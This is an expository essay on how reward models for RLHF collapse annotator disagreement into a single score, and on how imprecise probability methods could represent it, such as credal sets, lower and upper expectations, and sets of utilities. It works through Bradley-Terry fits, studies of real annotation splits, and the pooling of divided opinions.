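# Imprecise probability for disagreement in learned preference models

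## How preference models turn disagreement into one number

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems often want behaviour that no test can check, such as writing the better of two poems or giving advice that is as blunt as it should be. So they ask people to compare outputs, fit a statistical model to the answers, and train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. A *preference model* gives the probability that a person prefers one option to another. A *reward model* gives each response a numerical score and is usually fitted to such comparisons.

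People disagree about these comparisons, and the same person may answer differently next week. The standard models represent both kinds of variation with a single probability or score. Imprecise probability is a family of methods, much of it older than language models, that instead keeps a set of probabilities (a *credal set*) when the evidence does not single one out. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on what information the single number loses, and the loss starts in the ordinary training pipeline.

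### From comparisons to a score

An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows that the interfaces for this vary. Some allow a tie, but the one for Anthropic's early Claude models had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the judgement to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response for training. Some disagreement is lost even earlier. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, excluded 15% of samples because annotators reached no consensus.

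The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the responses, $A \succ B$ means that a person prefers $A$, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain the assumptions behind the formula in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Each response has a utility equal to its reward plus random noise, and the annotator picks the response with the higher utility. The noise has the same distribution for every response, so the model can represent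 more disagreement only as a smaller gap between the two rewards.

Fitting means choosing the parameters $\phi$ of the reward function (in practice, the weights of a language model with a scoring layer on top) to maximise the likelihood of the labels:

$$L(\phi) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(z_i)^{c_i}\,\big(1-\sigma(z_i)\big)^{1-c_i}, \qquad z_i = r_\phi(x_i, a_i) - r_\phi(x_i, b_i)$$

There are $n$ labels. For label $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two responses, $z_i$ is the reward gap, and $c_i$ is 1 if the annotator chose $a_i$ and 0 otherwise.

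If 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 60 prefer A, the log-likelihood is $60 \ln \sigma(z) + 40 \ln(1-\sigma(z))$. Its slope is $60 - 100\,\sigma(z)$, which is zero when $\sigma(z) = 0.6$, so the fitted gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A pipeline that first takes a majority vote does worse, because it records a 60–40 split the same way as a unanimous vote.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a *policy*, the system itself seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, against the fitted reward:

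$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the distribution of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, normally the model before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

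The best policy has a closed form, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. With the 60–40 split, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy gave A and B equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time that it gives either, which matches the annotators. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 58, and A's share is 98%. So $\beta$, which is meant to limit drift from the reference policy, also controls how strongly the trained policy favours the majority's choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, doesn't avoid this problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO keeps the same single-reward assumption.

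### What a 60–40 split can hide

The 60 votes for A might come from 100 people who all waver, each picking A with probability 0.6. They might also come from two groups of 50 people with firm views, where 45 people in one group and 15 in the other prefer A. The likelihood depends only on the counts 60 and 40, so the fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases, and more careful fitting can't distinguish them.

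Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. They describe the responses to a pair by three quantities: the average preference $\mu$, on a scale from −1 to 1; the persistent disagreement $\tau$, which is the variance across people of each person's average answer; and the share $\alpha$ of responses that are really neither A nor B (a tie, a refusal, an inability to rank). Anonymous forced choices determine only $\mu$. Every $\alpha$ up to $1-|\mu|$ fits the data equally well, and so does every $\tau$ up to $1-\alpha-\mu^2$. For the 60–40 split, $\mu$ is 0.2, so $\alpha$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 and $\tau$ anywhere from 0 to 0.96. The proof assumes that people with no preference are equally likely to pick A or B when forced to choose. If they favoured one option by an unknown amount, the data would not fix $\mu$ exactly either.

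Their algebra also shows which extra questions would help. The table applies it to the two cases above and to a third, in which 20 of 100 people prefer A and the other 80 toss a coin. The calculations treat annotators as random draws from a large population with these proportions.

| Who is behind the labels | Labels for A | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Would abstain if allowed |
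|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Two groups with firm views | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 in 100 prefer A, 80 have no preference | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The standard pipeline collects only the data in the second and third columns. Asking the same person again reveals $\tau$, which is exactly twice the difference between the two disagreement rates, and an abstain button reveals $\alpha$. Saravanan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data built from their own proofs, where a rule had to decide whether to average the disagreement away, personalise, or ask further questions. The rule stayed near chance when it had only 512 anonymous labels per pair, but it reliably recovered the right action once repeats and abstentions were added. This test checks the mathematics and is not evidence about human annotators.

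Repeat labels do not identify the groups, though. Sixty firm supporters of A scattered at random through the population would give the same row as the two groups of 50. Locating a group requires facts about the annotators or an assumption. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) has a toy case with two annotators in which a correct model of how they choose recovers each one's preferences without annotator IDs. So the cases can sometimes be separated, but here the assumed model supplies information missing from the labels, and a developer with real annotators seldom knows the correct model.

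A more flexible reward model does not solve this problem by itself. One such model gives each response a mean reward and a variance, but Fang and colleagues show that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, a 60–40 split fits a mean gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, and equally a gap of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. They fix the scale by adding two coarse labels per response, which record whether its quality meets a low threshold and a high one. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) replace the bell curve with a generative model whose reward distribution can have several peaks. They report more peaks where repeated human annotations disagree more. But when they train on pairwise data alone, they build the targets from a fixed margin between winner and loser,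 so the only information they use from each label is which response won, and two peaks in the model's output do not prove that annotators form two camps.

Forced choices also do not record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose the 60 each gain one unit of utility from getting A instead of B, and the 40 each lose three. Average utility is then 0.6 units higher with B, but the fitted reward is higher for A. Echenique and colleagues explain that under mixed preferences the Bradley-Terry fit converges, even with unlimited data, to a Borda rule, which ranks a response by how often it wins against the alternatives. They propose estimating average utility instead, using response times, since people choose faster when they care more. Preference datasets do not normally include those times. Whether average utility is the right target is also a moral question, which cannot be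 settled with preference labels.

### How often annotators split, and what reward models do then

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, is the reference study on real labels. The researchers obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets that had previously published only aggregates. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators, who scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers also restored the high-disagreement samples that the public release of HelpSteer2 had left out. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed on which response was better, unless no annotator had more than a slight preference. By that test, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

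The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes, then labelled 50 new pairs from each to check their agreement with one another. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.59 and 0.58. One pair can have several causes, so the columns need not add up to 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
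|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement comes from differences in taste or from prompts with two reasonable readings. Clear errors in a response cause only a minority of it, which is a problem for any pipeline that treats disagreement as noise.

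Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated scores, put the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

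They also asked whether a small reward gap could flag the contested pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly drawn split pair as more contested than a randomly drawn agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Every single-score model fell below that, from 0.400 to 0.494, including two large public reward models and the Bradley-Terry models trained on every individual label. In theory, a Bradley-Terry fit should leave a smaller gap on a 60–40 pair than on a unanimous one. But the network has to predict the gap on unseen pairs from their text, and features that divide people, such as length, may also push scores apart. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards or ratings did better, with 0.615 on MultiPref and at best 0.648 on HelpSteer2, but would still misclassify many pairs.

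Newer measurements support this. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 annotations on open-ended requests, with 25 people per example. They found that reward models were less well calibrated to human ratings when responses were of similar overall quality but divided the annotators. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn and were unanimous on about a quarter of the data. A language model acting as judge scored 0.93 on binary judgements where all five agreed and 0.755 where there was only a plurality. Headline benchmark scores hide this problem. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the top models agree with annotated preferences 94% and 84% of the time on the two editions of RewardBench, a standard test, but argues that a continuous score imposes a strict order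 even on equally good responses.

### Four sources of doubt

A 60–40 result can leave a developer unsure for four different reasons, and collecting more labels helps with only one of them.

**Too few labels.** If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, a 95% interval for the share who prefer A runs from about 50% to 70%, which puts the reward gap between 0.02 and 0.83. With 10,000 annotators and the same 60% share, the gap lies between 0.37 and 0.45. Uncertainty that shrinks with more data of the same kind is called *epistemic uncertainty*. Ensembles, which are sets of reward models trained separately, are meant to measure it.

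Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer A, 45 from one group and 15 from the other. Collecting a million more labels would pin down the 60% to several decimal places, but it wouldn't reduce the disagreement between the two groups.

The same person may judge the same responses differently when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. Ignoring ties, this is the rate we would expect if everyone picked their favourite 80% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for responses first marked "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, find similar inconsistency in ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, 19.91% of the near-identical items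 that the same annotator rated twice received scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The figure for PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, is 35.66%, but this overstates the inconsistency because four of the seven prompt pairs differed in how harmful they were. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the comparisons still differed by more than 15 points. Asking people again measures this inconsistency but doesn't remove it, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers express no preference at all.

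**Not knowing whom the system will serve.** Lambert lists as an open question whether labels from paid workers transfer to end users. In the running example, suppose a share $w of eventual users resemble the first group, where 90% prefer A, and the rest resemble the second, where 30% do. The share of users who prefer A is then $0.3 + 0.6w$. It is 60% if the groups are equally common, 50% if the first group makes up a third of users, and 30% if the first group is absent. The matching reward gap ranges from −0.85 to 2.20, so even its sign is uncertain. A survey of the actual users would help estimate $w$, but more labels from the original pool would not. Without a survey, a developer can commit to a single value of $w$ or keep every probability from 0.3 to 0.9, which is a small credal set.

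## Credal sets, lower and upper probabilities, and sets of utilities

If a developer doesn't know the share $w$ of users who resemble the first group, the probability that a random user prefers A could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Imprecise probability gives rules for calculating with such a range without first choosing a number inside it. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed these rules for idealised bettors and choosers, not for reward models.

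### The set and its two bounds

A *credal set* is a set of admissible probability distributions over the same outcomes. Most writers take it to be closed, so that it includes its boundary, and convex, so that it includes every mixture $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)q$ of any two members $p$ and $q$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. An *extreme point* is a member that is not a mixture of other members. If users must prefer one of two options, a credal set can be given as a range of probabilities for one option, such as 0.3 to 0.9, and its extreme points are the two ends of the range. If users can also have no preference, there are three outcomes, the possible distributions form a triangle, and a credal set can be any closed convex shape inside it, with any number of corners.

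Let $f$ be a quantity that depends on the outcome $\omega$, such as how much a user gains. Its *lower expectation* and *upper expectation* over the credal set $\mathcal{C}$ are

$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)f(\omega),\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)f(\omega).$$

If $f$ is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, these are the event's lower and upper probabilities. For the event "the user prefers A", they are 0.3 and 0.9.

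Each bound determines the other, because the largest value of a quantity is minus the smallest value of its negative. So $\overline{E}(f)=-\underline{E}(-f)$, and the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. The lower probability that a user prefers B is therefore 0.1 and the upper probability is 0.7. The lower probabilities of the two answers add up to 0.4, which is 0.6 short of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this shortfall as the degree to which the evidence leaves the question open. The shortfall is always zero with a single probability.

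Finding the bounds only requires checking the extreme points. If $p$ is a mixture of $q$ and $r$, the expectation of $f$ under $p$ is the same mixture of its expectations under $q$ and $r$, so at least one of these is no higher than the expectation under $p$. With finitely many outcomes, every member of a closed convex set is a mixture of extreme points, so some extreme point gives the minimum and some extreme point gives the maximum.

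In the earlier example, getting A instead of B is worth 1 to a user who prefers A and −3 to a user who prefers B. The expected gain from showing A is therefore $p-3(1-p)=4p-3$, which is −1.8 at $p=0.3$ and 0.6 at $p=0.9$, the two ends of the range. A developer who settled on $p=0.6$ would calculate a gain of −0.6 and show B. The whole set doesn't determine which to show, because it includes values of $p$ above 0.75, where A is better, and values below 0.75, where B is better.

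A separate interval for each question would not be enough, because the answers depend on the same $w$. If 20% of the first group and 80% of the second prefer C to D in a second comparison, the share of users who prefer C is $0.8-0.6w$, which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If a user is shown A in the first comparison and C in the second, the expected number of preferred responses is $(0.3+0.6w)+(0.8-0.6w)$, which is 1.1 for every $w$. The two intervals alone would allow any value from 0.5 to 1.7.

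### One bettor, one undecided mind, or many people

In a 1991 book, the statistician Peter Walley interpreted the bounds as buying and selling prices. As Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, a person would buy an uncertain reward at any price below its lower expectation and sell it at any price above its upper expectation. Walley calls these bounds lower and upper *previsions*. If a ticket pays €1 when the next user prefers A, someone with the credal set from 0.3 to 0.9 buys it for less than 30 cents, sells it for more than 90 cents, and does neither in between. Bruno de Finetti's older betting argument for ordinary probability required a single price for buying and selling, so anyone unwilling to buy at 50 cents had to be willing to sell at 50 cents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, C.A.B. Smith questioned this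 requirement in 1961, and Walley built his theory on a weaker one that lets the two prices differ.

Some prices are still irrational. Paying 60 cents for a ticket on A and 50 cents for a ticket on B loses 10 cents whatever the user prefers. Walley's main condition, *coherence*, also excludes prices that do not fit together. Suppose a person would pay 30 cents for the A ticket and 20 cents for the B ticket, but wants 90 cents to sell the A ticket. The two tickets together always pay €1, so buying the B ticket for 20 cents has exactly the same result as selling the A ticket for 80. She should lower her selling price to 80 cents. If she has prices for all gambles, they are coherent exactly when

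$$\underline{E}(f)\ge \inf f,\qquad \underline{E}(\lambda f)=\lambda\,\underline{E}(f)\ \text{ for }\lambda>0,\qquad \underline{E}(f+g)\ge \underline{E}(f)+\underline{E}(g).$$

Here $\inf f$ is the lowest payoff of $f$. Miranda's survey also connects this to credal sets with a theorem: prices are coherent if and only if they are the lower expectations of a closed convex set of probabilities. So a person who trades by Walley's rules acts as if she had a credal set, even if she has never thought about probabilities.

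The philosopher Isaac Levi treated a credal set as a state of belief in which each distribution is permissible and the person suspends judgement among them. He distinguished this from having an exact degree of belief but being unable to report it exactly. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he writes that declining to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify one. Someone who must give a single probability of heads will say 0.5 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin nobody has ever tossed. With credal sets, they can give 0.5 for the first and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

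Jon Williamson objects that this only moves the false precision to the endpoints. If 0.6 is too exact, then so are endpoints of 0.3 and 0.9, and we seem to need a set of sets, and then a set of those. He would stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that all models of belief simplify, and that we should add levels only as far as a problem requires, so a set is worth having if the decision depends on it. But Williamson's objection does apply to the running example, because each endpoint is an estimate from 50 people.

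Walley's bettor and Levi's undecided thinker are each one person, but the members of a credal set can also be the opinions of different people. For example, one forecaster might give a probability of 0.9 that the next user will prefer A, and another might give 0.3. If they run a fund together and trade only when both agree, the fund will buy the A ticket below 30 cents and sell it above 90, just like Walley's cautious bettor. Yet each forecaster has a single fair price, and neither has suspended judgement. Levi argued that one person can be in conflict in the same way as a committee, and he used the same sets for both. Using the same sets is mathematically reasonable, but it means that anyone who publishes a credal set has to explain what its members are.

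Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, measure epistemic uncertainty by the gap between a lower probability and the matching upper probability. They tested the measure on selective classification, where a model may decline to classify an input, not on human preferences. For a developer who doesn't know $w$, the gap of 0.6 is epistemic, since a survey of users would shrink it. The gap is just as wide if 0.9 and 0.3 describe the settled tastes of two groups, but then no survey will close it.

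### Simpler and richer models

Specifying a whole credal set can take a lot of work, and several related models keep less information. Suppose a user may prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, and the developer knows only that users who prefer A are at least as common as users who prefer B. The credal set then contains every distribution with $p(A)\ge p(B)$.

*Probability intervals* bound each outcome separately. Here they record only that $p(B)$ is at most 0.5, which allows 10% A, 50% B and 40% no preference, even though the developer knows that this is false. Lower probabilities for combinations of outcomes don't help, because the only informative one is that "A or no preference" has a probability of at least 0.5, which is the same bound on B.

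*Belief functions*, from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, put weight on sets of outcomes as well as on single ones. If 30% of people are known to prefer A, 10% are known to prefer B, and the other 60% prefer one or the other but haven't answered, the 60% goes on the set {A, B}. The belief in A is then 0.3, and its upper counterpart, called plausibility, is 0.9. Belief functions are a natural way to record missing answers, but they are a special kind of lower probability, so they can't express the bare comparison between A and B either.

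Lower expectations, which Walley calls lower previsions, can express the judgement that the user is at least as likely to prefer A as B. Let $g$ be 1 if the user prefers A, −1 if the user prefers B and 0 otherwise. Its lower expectation is 0 over the developer's credal set, but −0.5 over the larger set that the intervals allow. Ordinary probabilities of events determine every expectation, but Miranda points out that lower probabilities do not determine every lower expectation, which is why Walley's theory starts from rewards rather than events.

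The simpler models are cheaper to compute with. Belief functions and probability intervals are *2-monotone*: for any events $X$ and $Y$,

$$\underline{P}(X\cup Y)+\underline{P}(X\cap Y)\ \ge\ \underline{P}(X)+\underline{P}(Y).$$

When the lower probabilities are 2-monotone, a Choquet integral gives the smallest expectation of $f$ compatible with them. The integral adds up the lower probabilities that $f$ exceeds each successive level. Chau and colleagues note that without 2-monotonicity, it may give only a bound on the worst case.

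A *set of desirable gambles* can contain more information than a credal set. It consists of the gambles a person would accept, so it can record whether she would buy the A ticket at exactly 30 cents, which her lower prevision does not determine. Such sets also help with updating on events of probability zero.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

So far the uncertainty has been about a fact, how many users have a certain taste. People can also agree on all the facts and disagree about what is good. Suppose A is blunt medical advice and B is gentle medical advice. Users follow A with probability $q$ but are always hurt by it, and they follow B with probability 0.2 and are not hurt. If following the advice has utility 1 and being hurt has utility $-h$, then A's expected utility minus B's is $q-0.2-h$.

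If everyone agrees that $h$ is 0.3 but $q$ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the advantage of A lies between −0.1 and 0.3. A set of probabilities represents this uncertainty, and a trial of the two responses would narrow that set. If everyone agrees that $q$ is 0.6 but people put $h$ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the advantage lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A set of utilities represents this disagreement, which no trial will resolve because it is about how much hurt feelings matter.

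When people differ on both probabilities and utilities, a set of probability-utility pairs preserves agreement that two separate sets can hide. Suppose some people believe $q=0.8$ and $h=0.5$, while others believe $q=0.5$ and $h=0.2$. All of them put the advantage of A at 0.1. A developer who stored the probabilities and utilities separately and allowed every combination would also admit $q=0.5$ with $h=0.5$, which makes A worse by 0.2. Nobody holds that view, but including it would hide the fact that everyone prefers A. Replacing the set of pairs with one compromise pair can also destroy agreement, according to a theorem of Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

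*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) sorts economists' models of incomplete preferences the same way, into those with incomplete beliefs, incomplete tastes, or both. Preference models blur the distinction between beliefs and tastes. The share of users who prefer A to B is a fact about users, but a Bradley-Terry model converts it into a reward gap between A and B, and training then uses the gap as a measure of value. Uncertainty about who the users are then looks the same as disagreement about how good A is.

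### Preferences without completeness

Representing preferences by a set of utilities follows from fairly ordinary assumptions. The classical theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Given a prompt, a policy is a lottery over responses. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a single utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries. One of these axioms is *completeness*, which requires that, for any two lotteries, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent.

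Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops this assumption. McCarthy and colleagues recount that he thought all the axioms were implausible as descriptions of people, but that only completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Without completeness, two options can be *incomparable* for a person, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A single utility function can agree with all the comparisons she does make, but it also ranks the pairs she leaves unranked.

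Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok solved this in 2004 with a set $U$ of utility functions. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states their result as

$$p\succsim q\iff \mathbb{E}_p[u]\ge\mathbb{E}_q[u]\ \text{ for every } u\in U,$$

where $p\succsim q$ means that lottery $p$ is at least as good as lottery $q$. With finitely many outcomes, such a set exists if and only if the preferences satisfy three conditions. They are transitive, and every lottery is at least as good as itself. They satisfy *independence*, which means that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes the comparison. And they are continuous, so a comparison that holds all along a converging sequence of mixtures also holds at the limit.

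The proof is geometric. Independence means that the preference between two lotteries $p$ and $q$ depends only on the difference $p-q$, because whatever they have in common cancels out. The differences that are improvements form a convex cone, since adding two improvements or scaling one up gives another improvement, and continuity makes the cone closed. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space here is the set of differences to which one utility function gives a nonnegative value, and these functions make up $U$.

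For example, let the first group's utilities for responses A, B and C be 1, 0 and 0.8, and the second group's be 0, 1 and 0.8. The groups disagree about every pair of responses. But a policy that tosses a coin between A and B has an expected utility of 0.5 for both groups, so everyone prefers C to the coin toss. If C's utility were 0.3 for both groups, each group would still rank the three responses the same way, but everyone would prefer the coin toss. So even perfect records of how each group ranks single responses do not determine $U$. Questions about lotteries would help, but preference datasets rarely include them. A Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by making the extra assumption that strength of preference can be inferred from how consistently people choose.

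McCarthy and colleagues observe that few people's tastes satisfy the independence condition when the mixtures are of coffee, milk and sugar, but they find independence plausible as a norm for choices under uncertainty. They and Leonetti both prove that the theorem can fail for lotteries over uncountably many outcomes. This doesn't affect lotteries over text, since there are only countably many finite strings.

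Transitivity is a bigger problem if the preferences come from majority votes, because a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. No set of utilities can represent such a cycle if all of them must agree on each preference. Leonetti has a weaker theorem that doesn't assume transitivity or continuity, in which $p$ is at least as good as $q$ if every set in some family of sets of utility functions contains at least one function that agrees. Majority rule among three people fits this form, with the three possible pairs of people as the family. Every pair includes a supporter of $p$ if two of the three people favour $p$, but not if only one does.

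### Should the set be convex?

In Walley's theory, making a set of probabilities convex does not change its lower and upper expectations. For example, the set that contains only 0.3 and 0.9 gives the same bounds as the whole range between them, because both have the same extreme points. Miranda gives the example of a man who knows that an urn holds exactly ten balls and whose other beliefs leave twelve possible compositions. Adding all the mixtures of those twelve would not change the price he puts on any bet.

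It matters more when we ask which option is best under some member of the set. Suppose response C is worth 0.65 to everyone, A is worth 1 to users who prefer it to B and 0 to the rest, and the reverse holds for B. Then B is best if $p$ is 0.3 and A is best if $p$ is 0.9, but C is best if $p$ is 0.6. Under some decision rules, C is a defensible choice only if 0.6 belongs to the set.

Levi argued that mixtures of the conflicting probabilities belong in the credal set because they are potential resolutions of the conflict, and someone who suspends judgement should not exclude them in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear why weighted averages in particular should have this role. Averaging can also fail to preserve a judgement that both people share. Suppose two people agree that $X$ and $Y$ are independent events, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and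 the other gives each 2/3. The equal average of their probabilities gives $X$ and $Y$ together a probability of 5/18, but independence would require 1/4.

I think that whether this is a fault depends on what the average stands for.

If half of all users have one taste and half have another, their answers to two questions are correlated across the population, and the average describes this correctly. So a developer who doesn't know $w$ should use a convex set, because every point inside it is a possible population. If 0.9 and 0.3 are the tastes of two groups, their average, 0.6, may not match any user's taste.

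With preference models, one must also choose whether to average probabilities or reward gaps. The equally weighted average of the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6. The corresponding reward gaps, 2.20 and −0.85, average to about 0.67, which converts back to a probability of about 0.66. This second probability is higher because log-odds grow quickly as a probability approaches 1, so the group with the more lopsided choices has more influence.

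For a single pair of responses, both kinds of mixing produce the same range of probabilities, from 0.3 to 0.9. With three responses, the sets differ. For example, suppose members of the first group prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.9, while both probabilities are 0.3 in the second group. If each group follows a Bradley-Terry model, its reward gap between A and C is the sum of its gaps between A and B and between B and C, and this sum determines how often the group prefers A to C.

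| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Second group | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Equal average of probabilities | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Equal average of rewards | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

No reward function can produce the third row under the Bradley-Terry model, since 0.60 and 0.60 would require 0.69 in the last column. Yet that row correctly describes a population split evenly between the groups. A convex set of reward functions excludes the row, while a convex set of probabilities includes it but has members that no single Bradley-Terry reward model can match.

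Mixing utilities preserves unanimous comparisons, because if every group's expected utility is at least as high for $p$ as for $q$, so is any weighted average of them. But equal weights have no special status, since multiplying one group's utilities by ten changes none of the preferences in the multi-utility theorem but moves the average a long way towards that group. The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale by how consistently people choose, and a group that chooses more consistently does not necessarily care more. A developer who wants to predict users' choices should therefore mix probabilities, while one who wants a compromise reward must first decide how to compare the strength of different groups' preferences.

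## What a divided group still agrees on

Averaging a group's probabilities or rewards replaces the group with one imaginary member. People who disagree about a lot usually still agree on something, and the imaginary member may reject it. The main argument for keeping everyone's opinions in a set is that whatever all the members accept stays accepted.

### Pooling and independence

The standard way to average opinions is *linear pooling*, which gives each event a weighted average of the members' probabilities for it. Pooling preserves many shared judgements. If every member thinks rain is more likely than not, the pooled probability of rain is also above one half, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the members' probabilities.

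But the pool can fail to preserve a shared judgement of independence, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose two forecasters agree that tomorrow's rain is independent of today's toss of a biased coin. One gives rain and heads a probability of 0.2 each, and the other gives each 0.8. The pool averages these to 0.5 for each event. It gives rain and heads together a probability of 0.34, the average of 0.04 and 0.64, but independence would require 0.25.

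Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, bases a betting argument on a similar case. If the forecasters adopt the pool but still treat the coin as irrelevant to the weather, they have two prices for a ticket that pays €1 on rain and heads. The pool gives 34 cents, and multiplying the probabilities of rain and heads gives 25. A bettor who sells them the ticket at 34 cents and buys it back at 25 makes 9 cents whatever happens. If they instead accept 0.34 and give up independence, heads raises their probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.68. They ought then to pay to see the coin before forecasting the weather, which Elkin calls absurd.

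The philosophers Lehrer and Wagner, whom Elkin quotes, thought such violations of "negligible epistemic significance". The figure of 0.68 is also sometimes correct. If one of the forecasters is right about everything and nobody knows which, heads is evidence for the one who expected heads, and she also expects rain. Elkin gives the example of two urns with the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white and one red. Two people are each certain of a different answer, so neither thinks that a draw from the first urn is informative about the second. Once they discover the disagreement, the draw becomes very informative. If they give each other's view equal weight, pooling correctly makes a red ball from the second urn about 98% likely after a red ball from the first, although it handles the coin badly.

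The forecasters don't have to pool their probability functions if the group keeps both in a set. Both functions treat rain and heads as independent, and the probability of both events ranges from 0.04 to 0.64. Adding all mixtures of the two functions to the set, as Levi's and Walley's theories do, brings the dependence back, so Elkin permits convex sets but does not require them.

### The theorem on shared preferences

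The same arithmetic causes more trouble when it multiplies a probability by a utility. Suppose blunt medical advice is worth 0.2 more than gentle advice to every user, but it also hurts anxious users. If a share $p$ of users are anxious and the hurt reduces the value of blunt advice by $h$ for each of them, the average advantage of blunt advice is $0.2-ph$. One adviser thinks anxious users are rare but the hurt is serious ($p=0.2$, $h=0.8$). Another thinks anxious users are common but the hurt is minor ($p=0.8$, $h=0.2$). Both calculate an advantage of 0.04 and choose blunt advice. Averaging their estimates gives $p=h=0.5$ and an advantage of −0.05, which favors gentle advice.

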